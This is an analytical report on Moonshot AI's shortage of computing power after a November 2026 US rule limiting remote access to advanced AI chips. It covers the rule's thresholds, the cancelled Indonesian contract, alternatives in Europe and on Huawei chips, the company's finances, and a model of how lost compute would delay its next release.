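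The plan was at an early stage, though, and a company can change a model's size until pre-training begins. If Moonshot lost chips, it could train a smaller K4 to keep to its schedule, but that model might be less capable.

### Zhang's argument about scarcity

Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that scarcity "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," as Fortune reports. On this view, Moonshot has to find better methods than developers with plenty of chips, who can get by with wasteful ones.

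The company's work gives the argument some support. MuonClip made K2's training more reliable, and Moonshot estimates that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. But developers with plenty of chips improve their methods too, so scarcity may not have caused these gains. Zhang also had a reason to present the shortage of chips as an advantage when speaking to business leaders and investors.

Research into efficiency also needs computing power. To test whether a new method works in large models, developers train a series of smaller ones with and without it, and a company that loses chips can run fewer of these tests. Moonshot has also used its efficiency gains to build larger models, so its need for chips has kept growing. Another 2.5-fold gain would let it match K3 with far fewer chips, but a better and much larger K4 would need more.

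## The US rule of November 2026 and the cancelled Indonesian contract

Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips abroad because BIS had concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. It reached this conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

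BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026 with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public comments on it and that the agency can revise afterwards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The full text (RIN 0694-AK50) appeared on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice. Anyone can comment until 19 January 2027.

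### Who needs a licence

Whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre must apply for the licence, not Moonshot. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give certain foreign companies access to "a significant volume of computing power". In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, so failing to ask does not protect a seller.

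The rule covers any customer that has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) does. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, and the rule counts Hong Kong as part of China. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so the rule applies to it wherever the data centre is. A Singapore subsidiary of Moonshot would also be covered, because its parent is in Beijing. The rule includes indirect access, so a data centre that rents to a reseller has to consider who the final user is.

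Many data centres bought their chips before the rule existed. If one of them starts renting a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's newsletter, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. The rule's text is narrower and requires a licence to ship the chips or change their use. Wiley concludes that BIS has cut back but not entirely reversed its 2009 position. This affects enforcement because BIS's authority over a foreign data centre comes from the American technology inside it.

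The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the products covered: AI chips that already needed a licence for China (including the H100 and Blackwell chips), the servers and other computers that contain them, and related software and technology. The remote access rule doesn't cover memory chips sold separately. It still applies when a supplier puts an American chip in a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the value.

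The rule exempts only commercial recommender systems, so an online shop or social media company can still rent chips to choose which products or videos to show people. The exemption doesn't help Moonshot, which rents chips to train a general-purpose model.

### How BIS counts the chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that BIS also uses to decide which chips need a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. Press reports give the rounded figures of 750 and 330.

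BIS counts the computing power that one data centre supplies to the companies the rule covers. A data centre with 10,000 chips is under the limit if it rents only a few dozen to Chinese companies. BIS also adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to work as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. It does not add up all the computing power a customer rents worldwide.

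The rule is less clear about whether BIS would add together the computing power of several Chinese customers in the same data centre. One passage refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while others refer to "companies". Wiley's account uses the singular, which would allow each customer up to 12 million points, while Morrison Foerster's uses the plural, which suggests a shared limit. A cautious operator will probably assume the limit is shared until BIS clarifies this.

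Measured in racks of 72 Blackwell chips, the limit is easy to picture. Four racks fall below it and five exceed it:

| Chips rented | Score | Licence needed under the remote access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot rents four racks (288 B200s) in one data centre | 10.4 million | No |
| Moonshot rents five racks (360 B200s) in one data centre | 13.0 million | Yes |
| Moonshot rents 200 B200s in each of two linked data centres | 14.4 million | Yes |
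| Moonshot rents 288 B200s and another Chinese company rents 100 in the same data centre | 14.0 million | Yes, if the limit is shared |

Five racks would fit in a single room. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Almost all of these buildings are large enough to exceed it, but the rule applies only to the part that Chinese companies use. Four racks are enough for small experiments or for serving some customers, but far too few to finish a pre-training run like K3's in a reasonable time.

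### Licences and deadlines

BIS will review applications case by case, with no formal presumption of approval or refusal. This is more lenient than its policy on chips for data centres that Chinese companies own abroad, where it presumes refusal. On paper, an Indonesian company that wants to serve Moonshot has a better chance of getting a licence than Moonshot would have for its own data centre in Indonesia.

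The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule's restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from these countries to train advanced AI models on American chips. An official who followed that aim would find it hard to approve a cluster for training K4. An application to run a finished model for ordinary customers might have a better chance, although the bureau also worries about Chinese companies running advanced models.

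BIS also promised case-by-case review in January 2026, for H200 exports to China, but those shipments were still stalled six weeks later. A licence might therefore arrive too late to help, and it could come with demanding conditions. The January policy required the buyer to check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

Data centres that were already supplying more than the limit before 19 November have until 17 February 2027, 90 days, to get a licence. The rule requires them to have the licence by then, so a pending application may not be enough. Shipments of chips already on their way when the rule took effect can be completed until 21 December 2026.

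A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". Being unable to buy more American chips is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand or needs a new generation every few years, but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants. An earlier measure in 2026 was milder. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department would enforce licence requirements for shipments to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, but that measure did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had.

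### Shipments to five countries

The same document adds a second licence requirement, for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers chips sent there more likely than normal to end up elsewhere. This requirement has no 12-million-point limit and does not depend on who will use the chips, so an Indonesian data centre needs a licence for a single server even if all its customers are Indonesian. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

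An American cloud company can therefore still bring chips into Malaysia, but if it rents more than the limit to Moonshot there, the remote access rule applies to it as well.

The remote access rule covers data centres everywhere, but press accounts sometimes merge the two requirements. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, repeats a Financial Times report that the rule covers data centres in the five countries if they serve Chinese customers. A provider in Norway does not need a licence merely because of where it is, but it does need one if it supplies Moonshot with more than the limit.

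### The $150 million contract

Moonshot cancelled its contract for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the same week BIS announced the rule, The Information reported, citing two people. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) identifies the chips as Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300.

No public account gives the number of chips or the length of the contract, but the price allows a rough estimate. At the October rate of $7.72 an hour, $150 million buys about 19.4 million B300 hours, enough to run about 2,200 chips continuously for a year or 740 for three years. A large customer might have negotiated a lower rate and got more computing time.

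The contract was above the limit on any likely terms. To stay below 333 B200 chips, Moonshot would have had to spread the $150 million over more than six and a half years. The limit is lower for B300s because they score higher than B200s. The data centre would have needed a licence to serve Moonshot, and any chips it had not yet received would have needed a separate licence to enter Indonesia.

The cancelled contract was a substantial loss for training. Under the earlier assumptions for the Qingyang servers, 2,200 B300s could have repeated K3's main training run in about two months, if K3 used as much text as K2. But $150 million is a small part of the $5.5 billion that Moonshot had raised by July, so this was probably one of several sources of chips. No one has reported that Moonshot had begun using the Indonesian chips, so it may have lost computing power it was counting on for K4 while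 keeping everything it already had.

Moonshot gave up the contract without waiting to see how BIS would treat an application. It may have expected a refusal, or decided that it could not plan a training run around chips that might never arrive. It may also have had other reasons to leave, such as hoping for better terms elsewhere, since rental prices were already falling. The two people's account connects the cancellation with the rule only by its timing, though the connection is very plausible.

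### Data centres, banks and chip suppliers

Data centres across Asia were soon looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The claim comes from Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York company that is building an exchange for computing power and tracks more than 200 data centre companies. Jain said providers in the region that had been renting to Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity. He did not name the sellers or buyers, and his company stands to earn money from such trades.

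Liquid Compute's price index for an hour on a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The drop is only weak evidence of a loss of Chinese customers, because prices had already begun to fall in October, before BIS announced anything, and were still 58% higher than a year earlier, when an hour cost $4.55.

Some Chinese demand may have disappeared before the rule. On 9 November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Under that quota, data centres that depended on Chinese companies would have had to find other customers even without the rule.

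EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a second price series, in which a B300 cost $10.85 an hour on 28 November, 5.7% less than a week before, while the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52. The H100 and H200 also became more expensive. This B300 price is about 50% above Liquid Compute's, so the two series must measure different things, but the B300 price fell in both. If Chinese companies had released large numbers of chips of every kind, the B200 should have become cheaper too. Perhaps the data centres that served them had mostly bought the newest chips.

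Supply may also have grown for reasons unrelated to China. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that was testing the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips would never run out. But new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a China Times report that Stan cites. A general glut would normally shorten that wait, so it looks more as if finished capacity had become available in some places while buyers elsewhere were still waiting.

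Contracts are better evidence than prices. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Moonshot's contract would be about 1% of that. Delayed business can resume when a licence arrives, so the figure is an upper limit on the business lost to the rule so far. But such a large total only two weeks after the rule took effect suggests that many companies reacted as Moonshot did.

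Southeast Asian data centres are especially exposed because they depend on tenants and lenders. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented computing power. Large technology companies built 48% of working capacity in the United States for their own use, compared with 16% in Southeast Asia. A developer that borrowed to build for a Chinese tenant may now have neither the tenant nor the chips. SemiAnalysis found that banks had put some loans on hold, and The Business Times reports that banks were asking borrowers to say who used their chips and to prove that they were following the rule.

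Suppliers also restricted shipments. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to the same SemiAnalysis account. Radar Digital reports that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and Samsung, which makes memory for them, suspended supplies to China. They did so because another part of the rule makes it harder for manufacturers to show that an advanced chip doesn't need a licence if the company that designed it is in China or another country subject to the controls. Chinese chip designers that rely on these factories could therefore lose production just when Chinese AI developers want more of their chips.

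### Whether this amounts to a complete cut-off

Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all access to overseas computing power, but the rule legally leaves it some. Moonshot can still rent up to about 330 B200s in a data centre without anyone needing a licence, and more if BIS grants one. Until 17 February 2027 it can also keep using larger clusters that were already serving it. The rule doesn't cover chips made without controlled American technology.

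For training a flagship model, however, the rule may differ little from a complete cut-off. After February, Moonshot could have thousands of legally rented chips abroad and still be unable to pre-train K4 on them, because several small rentals would not replace the large cluster that pre-training needs. Joining the sites to work on the same job would probably make them "linked", so BIS would count them together. Moonshot would then need a licence for exactly the kind of work the rule is meant to prevent.

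Inference is much easier than training to divide into small blocks. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run finished models abroad. Moonshot would then have to reverse its current arrangement, since it rents computing power overseas mainly for training and probably runs most of its inference on H20s at home. Moving customers' requests abroad could free those chips, but H20s are slow at pre-training, so K4 would gain less than one might expect from the number of chips.

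Companies may also apply the rule more strictly than its text requires. A cautious bank may refuse to lend to any data centre with Chinese tenants, even one well below the limit, and an operator may turn Moonshot away to protect its next order from Nvidia. Governments also have reason to be careful, because the rule allows Washington to impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has already told 117 approved data centre projects to comply, according to the Financial Times report that Stan relays.

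The main reason to think Chinese companies will keep their access is that the rule will be hard to enforce. BIS can't inspect every data centre, so it relies on exporters and operators to find out who owns their customers, even though they earn money from those customers. SemiAnalysis estimates that chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite controls on physical shipments, which are in principle easier to trace than the use of a chip over the internet. If BIS enforces this rule no better, Chinese companies will keep a good deal of their overseas computing power.

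Moonshot is unlikely to escape notice, though. The White House had publicly accused it in July of using restricted chips, and BIS was already investigating Chinese companies' access to them. A provider would risk more by serving Moonshot than by serving a little-known company.

The legal position could also change. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data centre projects "significant but contestable", and advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together. BIS could raise or lower the threshold after comments close in January. A higher threshold of, say, 3,000 B200s in one data centre would make the rule much less serious for Moonshot.

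At its usual pace, Moonshot would release K4 around the middle of January 2027, about a month before the February deadline. The rule alone need not have delayed K4 if Moonshot already had enough chips abroad and its providers kept serving the company. A delay until the middle of 2027 would make more sense if Moonshot still had much of the training to do in November and had been relying on new capacity such as the Indonesian chips.

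## Moonshot's search for computing power in Europe and China

Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe before the US announced its rule. In early November 2026, CNBC reported that the company was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference but was also interested in training capacity. Hess reported that it was approaching "neoclouds", fairly new companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

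The emphasis on inference is consistent with the shortage that made Moonshot pause subscriptions in July. But a cluster of that size would also be very useful for training. If the chips were B200s with fast links between them, 8,000 could repeat K3's main training run in about 16 days, assuming again that K3 used as much text as K2. At the late November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, 8,000 chips would cost about $500 million a year, more than three times as much as the whole Indonesian contract.

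At least one provider was willing to negotiate with Moonshot, and others had reason to. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had already gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through Spring, a Singapore subsidiary. Nscale, a British neocloud, provided the access and got 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

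Nscale later signed deals worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and Anthropic, and Morales reports that the ByteDance contract helped it win them. A small provider might therefore take a Chinese customer to get started. But once it has large American customers and wants to sell shares in New York, it has much more to lose by breaking a US rule.

### Europe after the rule

The second of Reuters' unnamed sources said Moonshot stepped up its European search after the rule. Three weeks after CNBC's report, the earlier talks had evidently not ended its chip shortage.

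Moving to Europe avoids only the extra licence requirement for shipments to five countries, because the remote access rule applies to Moonshot everywhere. A cluster of 8,000 B200s would total about 288 million points, 24 times the limit. ByteDance's Norwegian chips alone would total about six times the limit.

Moonshot could try to stay within the law by dividing the 8,000 chips among about 25 unconnected data centres. This would not work for pre-training, but it could work for inference. About 330 B200s have enough memory to run perhaps ten copies of K3, and each copy can answer users without exchanging data with the others. Moonshot would still have to find 25 willing operators and pay its engineers to manage the small sites.

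Nvidia's own restrictions could also be an obstacle. Its partners already faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers. If that quota applies to all of a neocloud's chips, the company would need more than 16,000 to rent 8,000 to Moonshot.

Moonshot could also serve more K3 users through American cloud companies. It held early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model and asked for up to 30% of the revenue, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. The cloud companies would run K3 on their own chips for their own customers, so Moonshot would probably not count as the user of the computing power under the rule. Moonshot would earn money without finding chips, but it would still need somewhere to train K4.

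### Moving a training run to Chinese chips

Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training models on their chips. The largest is Huawei, whose Ascend 910C AI chip has about four fifths of the H100's rated computing speed. The difference can be larger in practice, because training software rarely uses all of a chip's speed.

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Common operations already work on both, but Moonshot would have to rewrite and tune the kernels for anything unusual. K3 has several unusual parts, including Kimi Delta Attention, and K4 will probably use some of them.

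AI has made this work easier than it was a year or two ago. An early version of K3 wrote most of the kernels for K3 itself, so newer models could probably translate many of them for Huawei's chips. Checking the translated kernels would take longer, because a kernel can run without crashing and still make small numerical errors that spoil the model after weeks of training. Moonshot would have to train smaller models on both kinds of chip and compare the results before starting a long run on Huawei's chips.

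The links between chips matter especially for a model like K3, because its experts sit on many chips that have to exchange large amounts of data at every step. Huawei is fairly strong at linking chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical links, compared with 72 Blackwell chips in one of Nvidia's racks. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing speed of the Nvidia rack but used almost four times as much electricity. The extra electricity is expensive, but China has plenty of it.

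The Ascend 910C's memory capacity is less of a problem than its memory speed. Training has to store the model's parameters, the corrections to them and a record of earlier corrections, which together take roughly 12 bytes per parameter. For a model of K3's size, that comes to about 34 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 260 910Cs, and a training cluster would have thousands. A B200 can read from its memory about two and a half times as fast as a 910C.

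Breakdowns also slow long training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Developers save their progress regularly so they can restart, but each failure wastes some work. If Huawei's chips fail more often or take longer to restart, a run could take much longer than expected from their speed alone.

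All this favours starting a new training run on Chinese chips over moving an existing one to them halfway through. If Moonshot had already begun pre-training K4 on Nvidia chips in November, it would probably do better to finish the run on Nvidia chips, even with fewer of them, and prepare Huawei chips for a later model.

### Models that developers have trained on Chinese chips

Tom's Hardware reported in its article on K3's training that a training researcher at a large Chinese technology company called it difficult or impossible to train frontier models on Chinese chips. The researcher said the chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and that buyers were waiting several months for them.

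It is possible to train a large model on Huawei's chips. In May 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. About 39 billion of the parameters were active, slightly more than in K2 but only three eighths as many as in K3. Huawei got about 30% of the chips' maximum speed, which is respectable for a model with many experts. But Huawei had designed the chips and written their software, and the engineers who did that work were available to help.

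DeepSeek's experience suggests that an outside company would have a harder time. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

Z.AI had more success, on a smaller scale. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image-generation model with about 16 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei hardware. This was a useful test of Huawei's software but a poor guide to training K4, which would need thousands of chips to work together for months.

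Chinese chips have made clearer progress in inference. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run the model on them, which could save Moonshot some work in moving K3 to the same chips. Inference is easier to move than training because the parameters no longer change and a failed server interrupts only the requests it was handling.

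Reinforcement learning falls between the two. Moonshot could use Ascend chips to run the model on practice tasks and Nvidia chips to update its parameters. But the two kinds of chip round numbers slightly differently, so the model doing the tasks would not behave exactly like the one Moonshot was training. Such small differences can make reinforcement learning unstable, though developers have ways to correct for them.

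Moonshot could therefore fairly soon use Chinese chips to serve customers and to do part of K4's post-training. Pre-training K4 on them looks possible but risky, especially on the first attempt.

### China's capacity and Moonshot's share of it

The person who described Moonshot's forecast to Reuters thought that the computing capacity available in China could not make up for what the company would lose abroad. Epoch AI's estimate of November 2026 seems to support this. It put the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, at only about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI noted that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

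But Moonshot needs far less computing power than Colossus 2 has. If Colossus 2 had the computing power of a million H100s, Horinger would have that of 70,000, and repeating K3's main training run in 90 days would take only a few thousand H100s. The numbers below again assume that K3 used as much text as K2 and that K4's main run needs 2.25 times as much computation as K3's. They also assume that training runs at 40% of maximum speed on Nvidia's chips and 30% on Huawei's.

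| Chip | Chips needed to repeat K3's main run in 90 days | Chips needed for the larger K4 run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 1,400 | 3,100 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,100 | 7,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 5,300 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 21,000 | 47,000 |

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If it did, K4's main training run would use about 2% of that year's production for three months. If experiments and post-training brought the total computation to four times that of the main run, and Moonshot spread the work over six months, it would need about 24,000 chips, or 4% of the year's production.

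That is a large share for one start-up, but not an absurd one. Even if Huawei made only half as many chips as it planned, China as a whole would have enough capacity to train K4. The person's claim is much more convincing if "available" means the capacity Moonshot can rent.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, all far larger than Moonshot, want the same chips in China because the US rule limits their use of overseas chips too. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot and run large cloud businesses, which might help it get capacity. But they also develop their own AI models and may not want to give a competitor chips they could use themselves.

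Moonshot would also need the chips close together. A cloud provider may have 12,000 chips in total but only a few hundred free at any one site. Moonshot's reported experience linking servers across data centres for K3 would help but not remove the problem, because Moonshot would need to adapt the software that worked between Nvidia servers for Huawei's.

Supply could get worse before it improves. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024, and the November rule has made foreign manufacturers more cautious. Huawei relies mainly on Chinese factories for its processors, so it should suffer less than designers that use TSMC, but those designers' customers may turn to Huawei.

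The waiting times matter most for K4. If Moonshot ordered chips in December 2026 and waited four months, it would receive them in April 2027. A three-month training run would then end in July if Moonshot had already moved its software and the first attempt succeeded, and the model would still need post-training. New Chinese chips are therefore unlikely to replace lost overseas ones in time for a release in the first half of 2027, though renting chips a provider had already installed would be quicker.

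Moonshot's other option is to use Nvidia chips inside China. The H20s that it uses for inference would be a poor choice, as the table shows. Blackwells would be much better, but Moonshot is already under suspicion over the ones it has reportedly used.

### Money

Moonshot probably has enough money for the chips it needs to train K4. It held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in cash at the end of 2025, according to Cheng's *Moonshot AI's IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. It then raised about $3 billion between January and May 2026 and, Bloomberg reported, another $3.5 billion in July. That adds up to about $8 billion, though Moonshot has since spent an unknown part of it. The investor document that Reuters saw gives a lower figure of $5.5 billion, which probably leaves out the July round.

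At $7.19 an hour, $1 billion would rent almost 16,000 B300s for a year. That is several times as many as K4's main run would need, so Moonshot could afford many experiments as well. Even at four and a half times the October price, the premium Bloomberg estimated for the disputed Qingyang servers, $1 billion would rent about 3,300.

Serving customers is a longer-term expense. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue grew by half between April and June 2026, to $300 million, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. A year's revenue at that rate would cover only about seven months' rent for the 8,000 chips Moonshot discussed in Europe. Revenue has probably grown since K3 came out, but unless it has grown a great deal, investors would still have to pay for much of an expansion on that scale.

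The shortage of chips also limits revenue. By August K3 had dropped out of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, although K2.5 and K2.6 had appeared in its rankings soon after their releases. Cheng suggests that limited computing capacity and K3's price may explain this. Price could well matter more, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than a tenth as much per task. Moonshot cut its prices in October, but lower prices attract more use, which requires more chips.

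Cheng takes the July pause as a sign that Moonshot's earlier spending on computing power may not have kept up with demand. This would make the shortage partly a planning mistake, which more spending can correct. But Moonshot was already having trouble finding Blackwells when it trained K3, so it may have wanted to buy more computing power than it could find.

Moonshot still has much less money than its American competitors. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing services in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Moonshot's $8 billion would have paid for about two months of OpenAI's 2026 plan. Moonshot's K4 can compete on a much smaller budget if the company's methods are efficient enough, but Moonshot can't buy chips long before it needs them to protect itself against a change in the rules.

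Selling shares to the public would help. At the end of 2025 Yang told staff that Moonshot was in no hurry to list because it could still raise large sums privately. After K3's success the company began asking its shareholders to approve the Hong Kong listing. A listed company can also sell more shares later. Z.AI raised about $4 billion in July 2026 by issuing new shares equal to 4.25% of its total after the issue. At Moonshot's October valuation of about $50 billion, selling the same percentage would raise about $2.1 billion.

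The US rule limits what Moonshot can do with this money. The company can pay for many small blocks of chips abroad, pay for Chinese chips and the engineers to adapt its software to them, or rent older Nvidia chips that are already in China. But a large overseas cluster requires a licence, however much Moonshot is willing to spend. Moonshot gave up the Indonesian deal that The Information described, even though it could easily afford it.

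The US Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot, The Next Web reports, which could make it harder for the company to raise money. Depending on the list, it could stop American investors from buying Moonshot's shares or American cloud companies from hosting K3. Even without a blacklisting, a stock market listing in the first quarter of 2027 would bring in money at about the time existing overseas clusters need licences. That is probably too late to pay for the chips that would keep K4 on its usual schedule.

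## Would losing overseas compute double the interval?

Losing chips delays only the work that depends on them. With half as many, a training run takes about twice as long, but engineers can write software or design tests as quickly as before. A simple calculation can therefore show how much compute Moonshot would have to lose before its release interval doubled. The calculation is only an illustration, and nobody has reported how Moonshot made its forecast.

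Let c be the share of a six-month interval that goes on compute-limited work, and f the fraction of its compute that Moonshot loses. The compute-limited part then takes 1/(1 − f) times as long, while the rest takes the same time as before:

new interval = 6(1 − c) + 6c/(1 − f) months

Setting the interval to twelve months and solving for f, the share of compute lost, gives f = 1/(1 + c), where c is the share of the work limited by compute. Doubling the interval would take a 50% loss of compute if all the work is compute-limited, 67% if half is, and 80% if a quarter is.

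| Compute lost | All work compute-limited (c = 1) | Half (c = 0.5) | A quarter (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 9 months | 7.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Half | 12 months | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| Two thirds | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 80% | 30 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 60 months | 33 months | 19.5 months |

The interval doubles only if Moonshot loses at least half its compute. So if the forecast is right and K4 needs no more compute than K3 did, Moonshot must do at least half of its compute-limited work abroad. The delay grows faster as the loss gets larger. With c at 0.5, the interval is 12 months after a loss of two thirds but 33 months after a loss of 90%, so a small error in Moonshot's estimate of what it would keep could change the forecast substantially.

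Only one of the three quantities in the formula, the six months, is public. Moonshot has not published c, and no public source gives the share of its compute that is abroad, which would determine f in a complete cut-off. According to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development. That suggests a large f, but "crucial" could mean 40% of the compute as easily as 90%, and The Information also reported that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Chinese data centres to train K3.

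### The interval already under way

The formula applies when Moonshot is short of chips from the first day of the interval. But K4's interval began with K3's release in July, and about 4.1 of the usual six months had passed when the US rule took effect on 19 November. If the work was on schedule and Moonshot lost its overseas chips that day, the remaining 1.9 months of work would have to take 7.9 months to double the interval and delay K4 until July 2027. Moonshot would have to lose 76% of its compute for that to happen if all the remaining work was compute-limited, or 87% if half of it was.

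A mid-2027 release is therefore harder to explain than a doubling of later intervals, unless K4 was already behind schedule or too large to finish in six months anyway.

Moonshot also works on several models at once, and the formula leaves this out. If Moonshot loses chips, it can use most of the remaining ones for K4 and postpone early experiments for the next model. K4 might then be only slightly late, with a much longer delay for the model after it.

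### Training K2 and K3 on 750 H100s

Under the rule, a data centre can rent Moonshot about 750 H100s without a licence. K2's main run needed about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, counting six operations per active parameter for each token. At 40% of an H100's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, 750 of them would take about 117 days to complete that run. They would take 156 days at 30% and 94 days at 50%.

The 16-bit speed is the right one for K2. Nvidia's chips can calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but according to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot avoided 8-bit calculation because early tests suggested it might make the model worse. If Moonshot has since solved that problem, newer runs could finish considerably sooner.

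K3 is harder to estimate because, as Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out, Moonshot did not disclose the amount of training text, the number or type of chips, or how long they ran. K2.5's base model was trained on about 30 trillion tokens in total, so K3 may well have used more than K2's 15.5 trillion. The table therefore includes both amounts for K3. It also includes a hypothetical K4 with 50% more active parameters than K3 and 50% more training text than the lower K3 estimate.

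| Model | Training text | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens (published) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 117 days |
| K3 | 15.5 trillion tokens (assumed) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 374 days |
| K3 | 30 trillion tokens (assumed) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 724 days |
| Larger K4 | 23 trillion tokens (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 841 days |

In 2025 Moonshot could have finished K2's main training run within six months on a block of compute that now needs no licence. K3's would have taken at least a year on the same block. The limit restricts Moonshot much more now because its models have grown.

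The estimates for K3 are slightly low because the six-operations rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with earlier text. That work adds little when the texts are short. Moonshot started K3 on texts of 8,000 and 64,000 tokens and moved to 256,000 and then a million only late in training, according to *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026). Kimi Delta Attention limits the extra work even for the longest texts.

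Moonshot's K2 report says that the compute available for training often changes, so the company designed K2's training to run on any multiple of 32 servers, or 256 chips. If Moonshot lost half of a large cluster, it could continue training on the rest at about half the speed. This supports the formula's assumption that a partial loss slows training without stopping it, at least while the remaining chips are in one place. With K2's arrangement, the largest group below the US limit would be 512 H100s, and K2's main run would take about 171 days on them.

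### Experiments and post-training

The main training run uses only part of the compute a new model needs. Epoch AI reached this conclusion for MiniMax and Z.AI by comparing their reported compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released about a quarter later. It allowed for this lag because developers spend much of the money months before a release. For example, it compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the estimated training cost of its 2025 models. The result depends on assumptions about chip prices and on how well the periods match, but it is the best public evidence about companies roughly like Moonshot.

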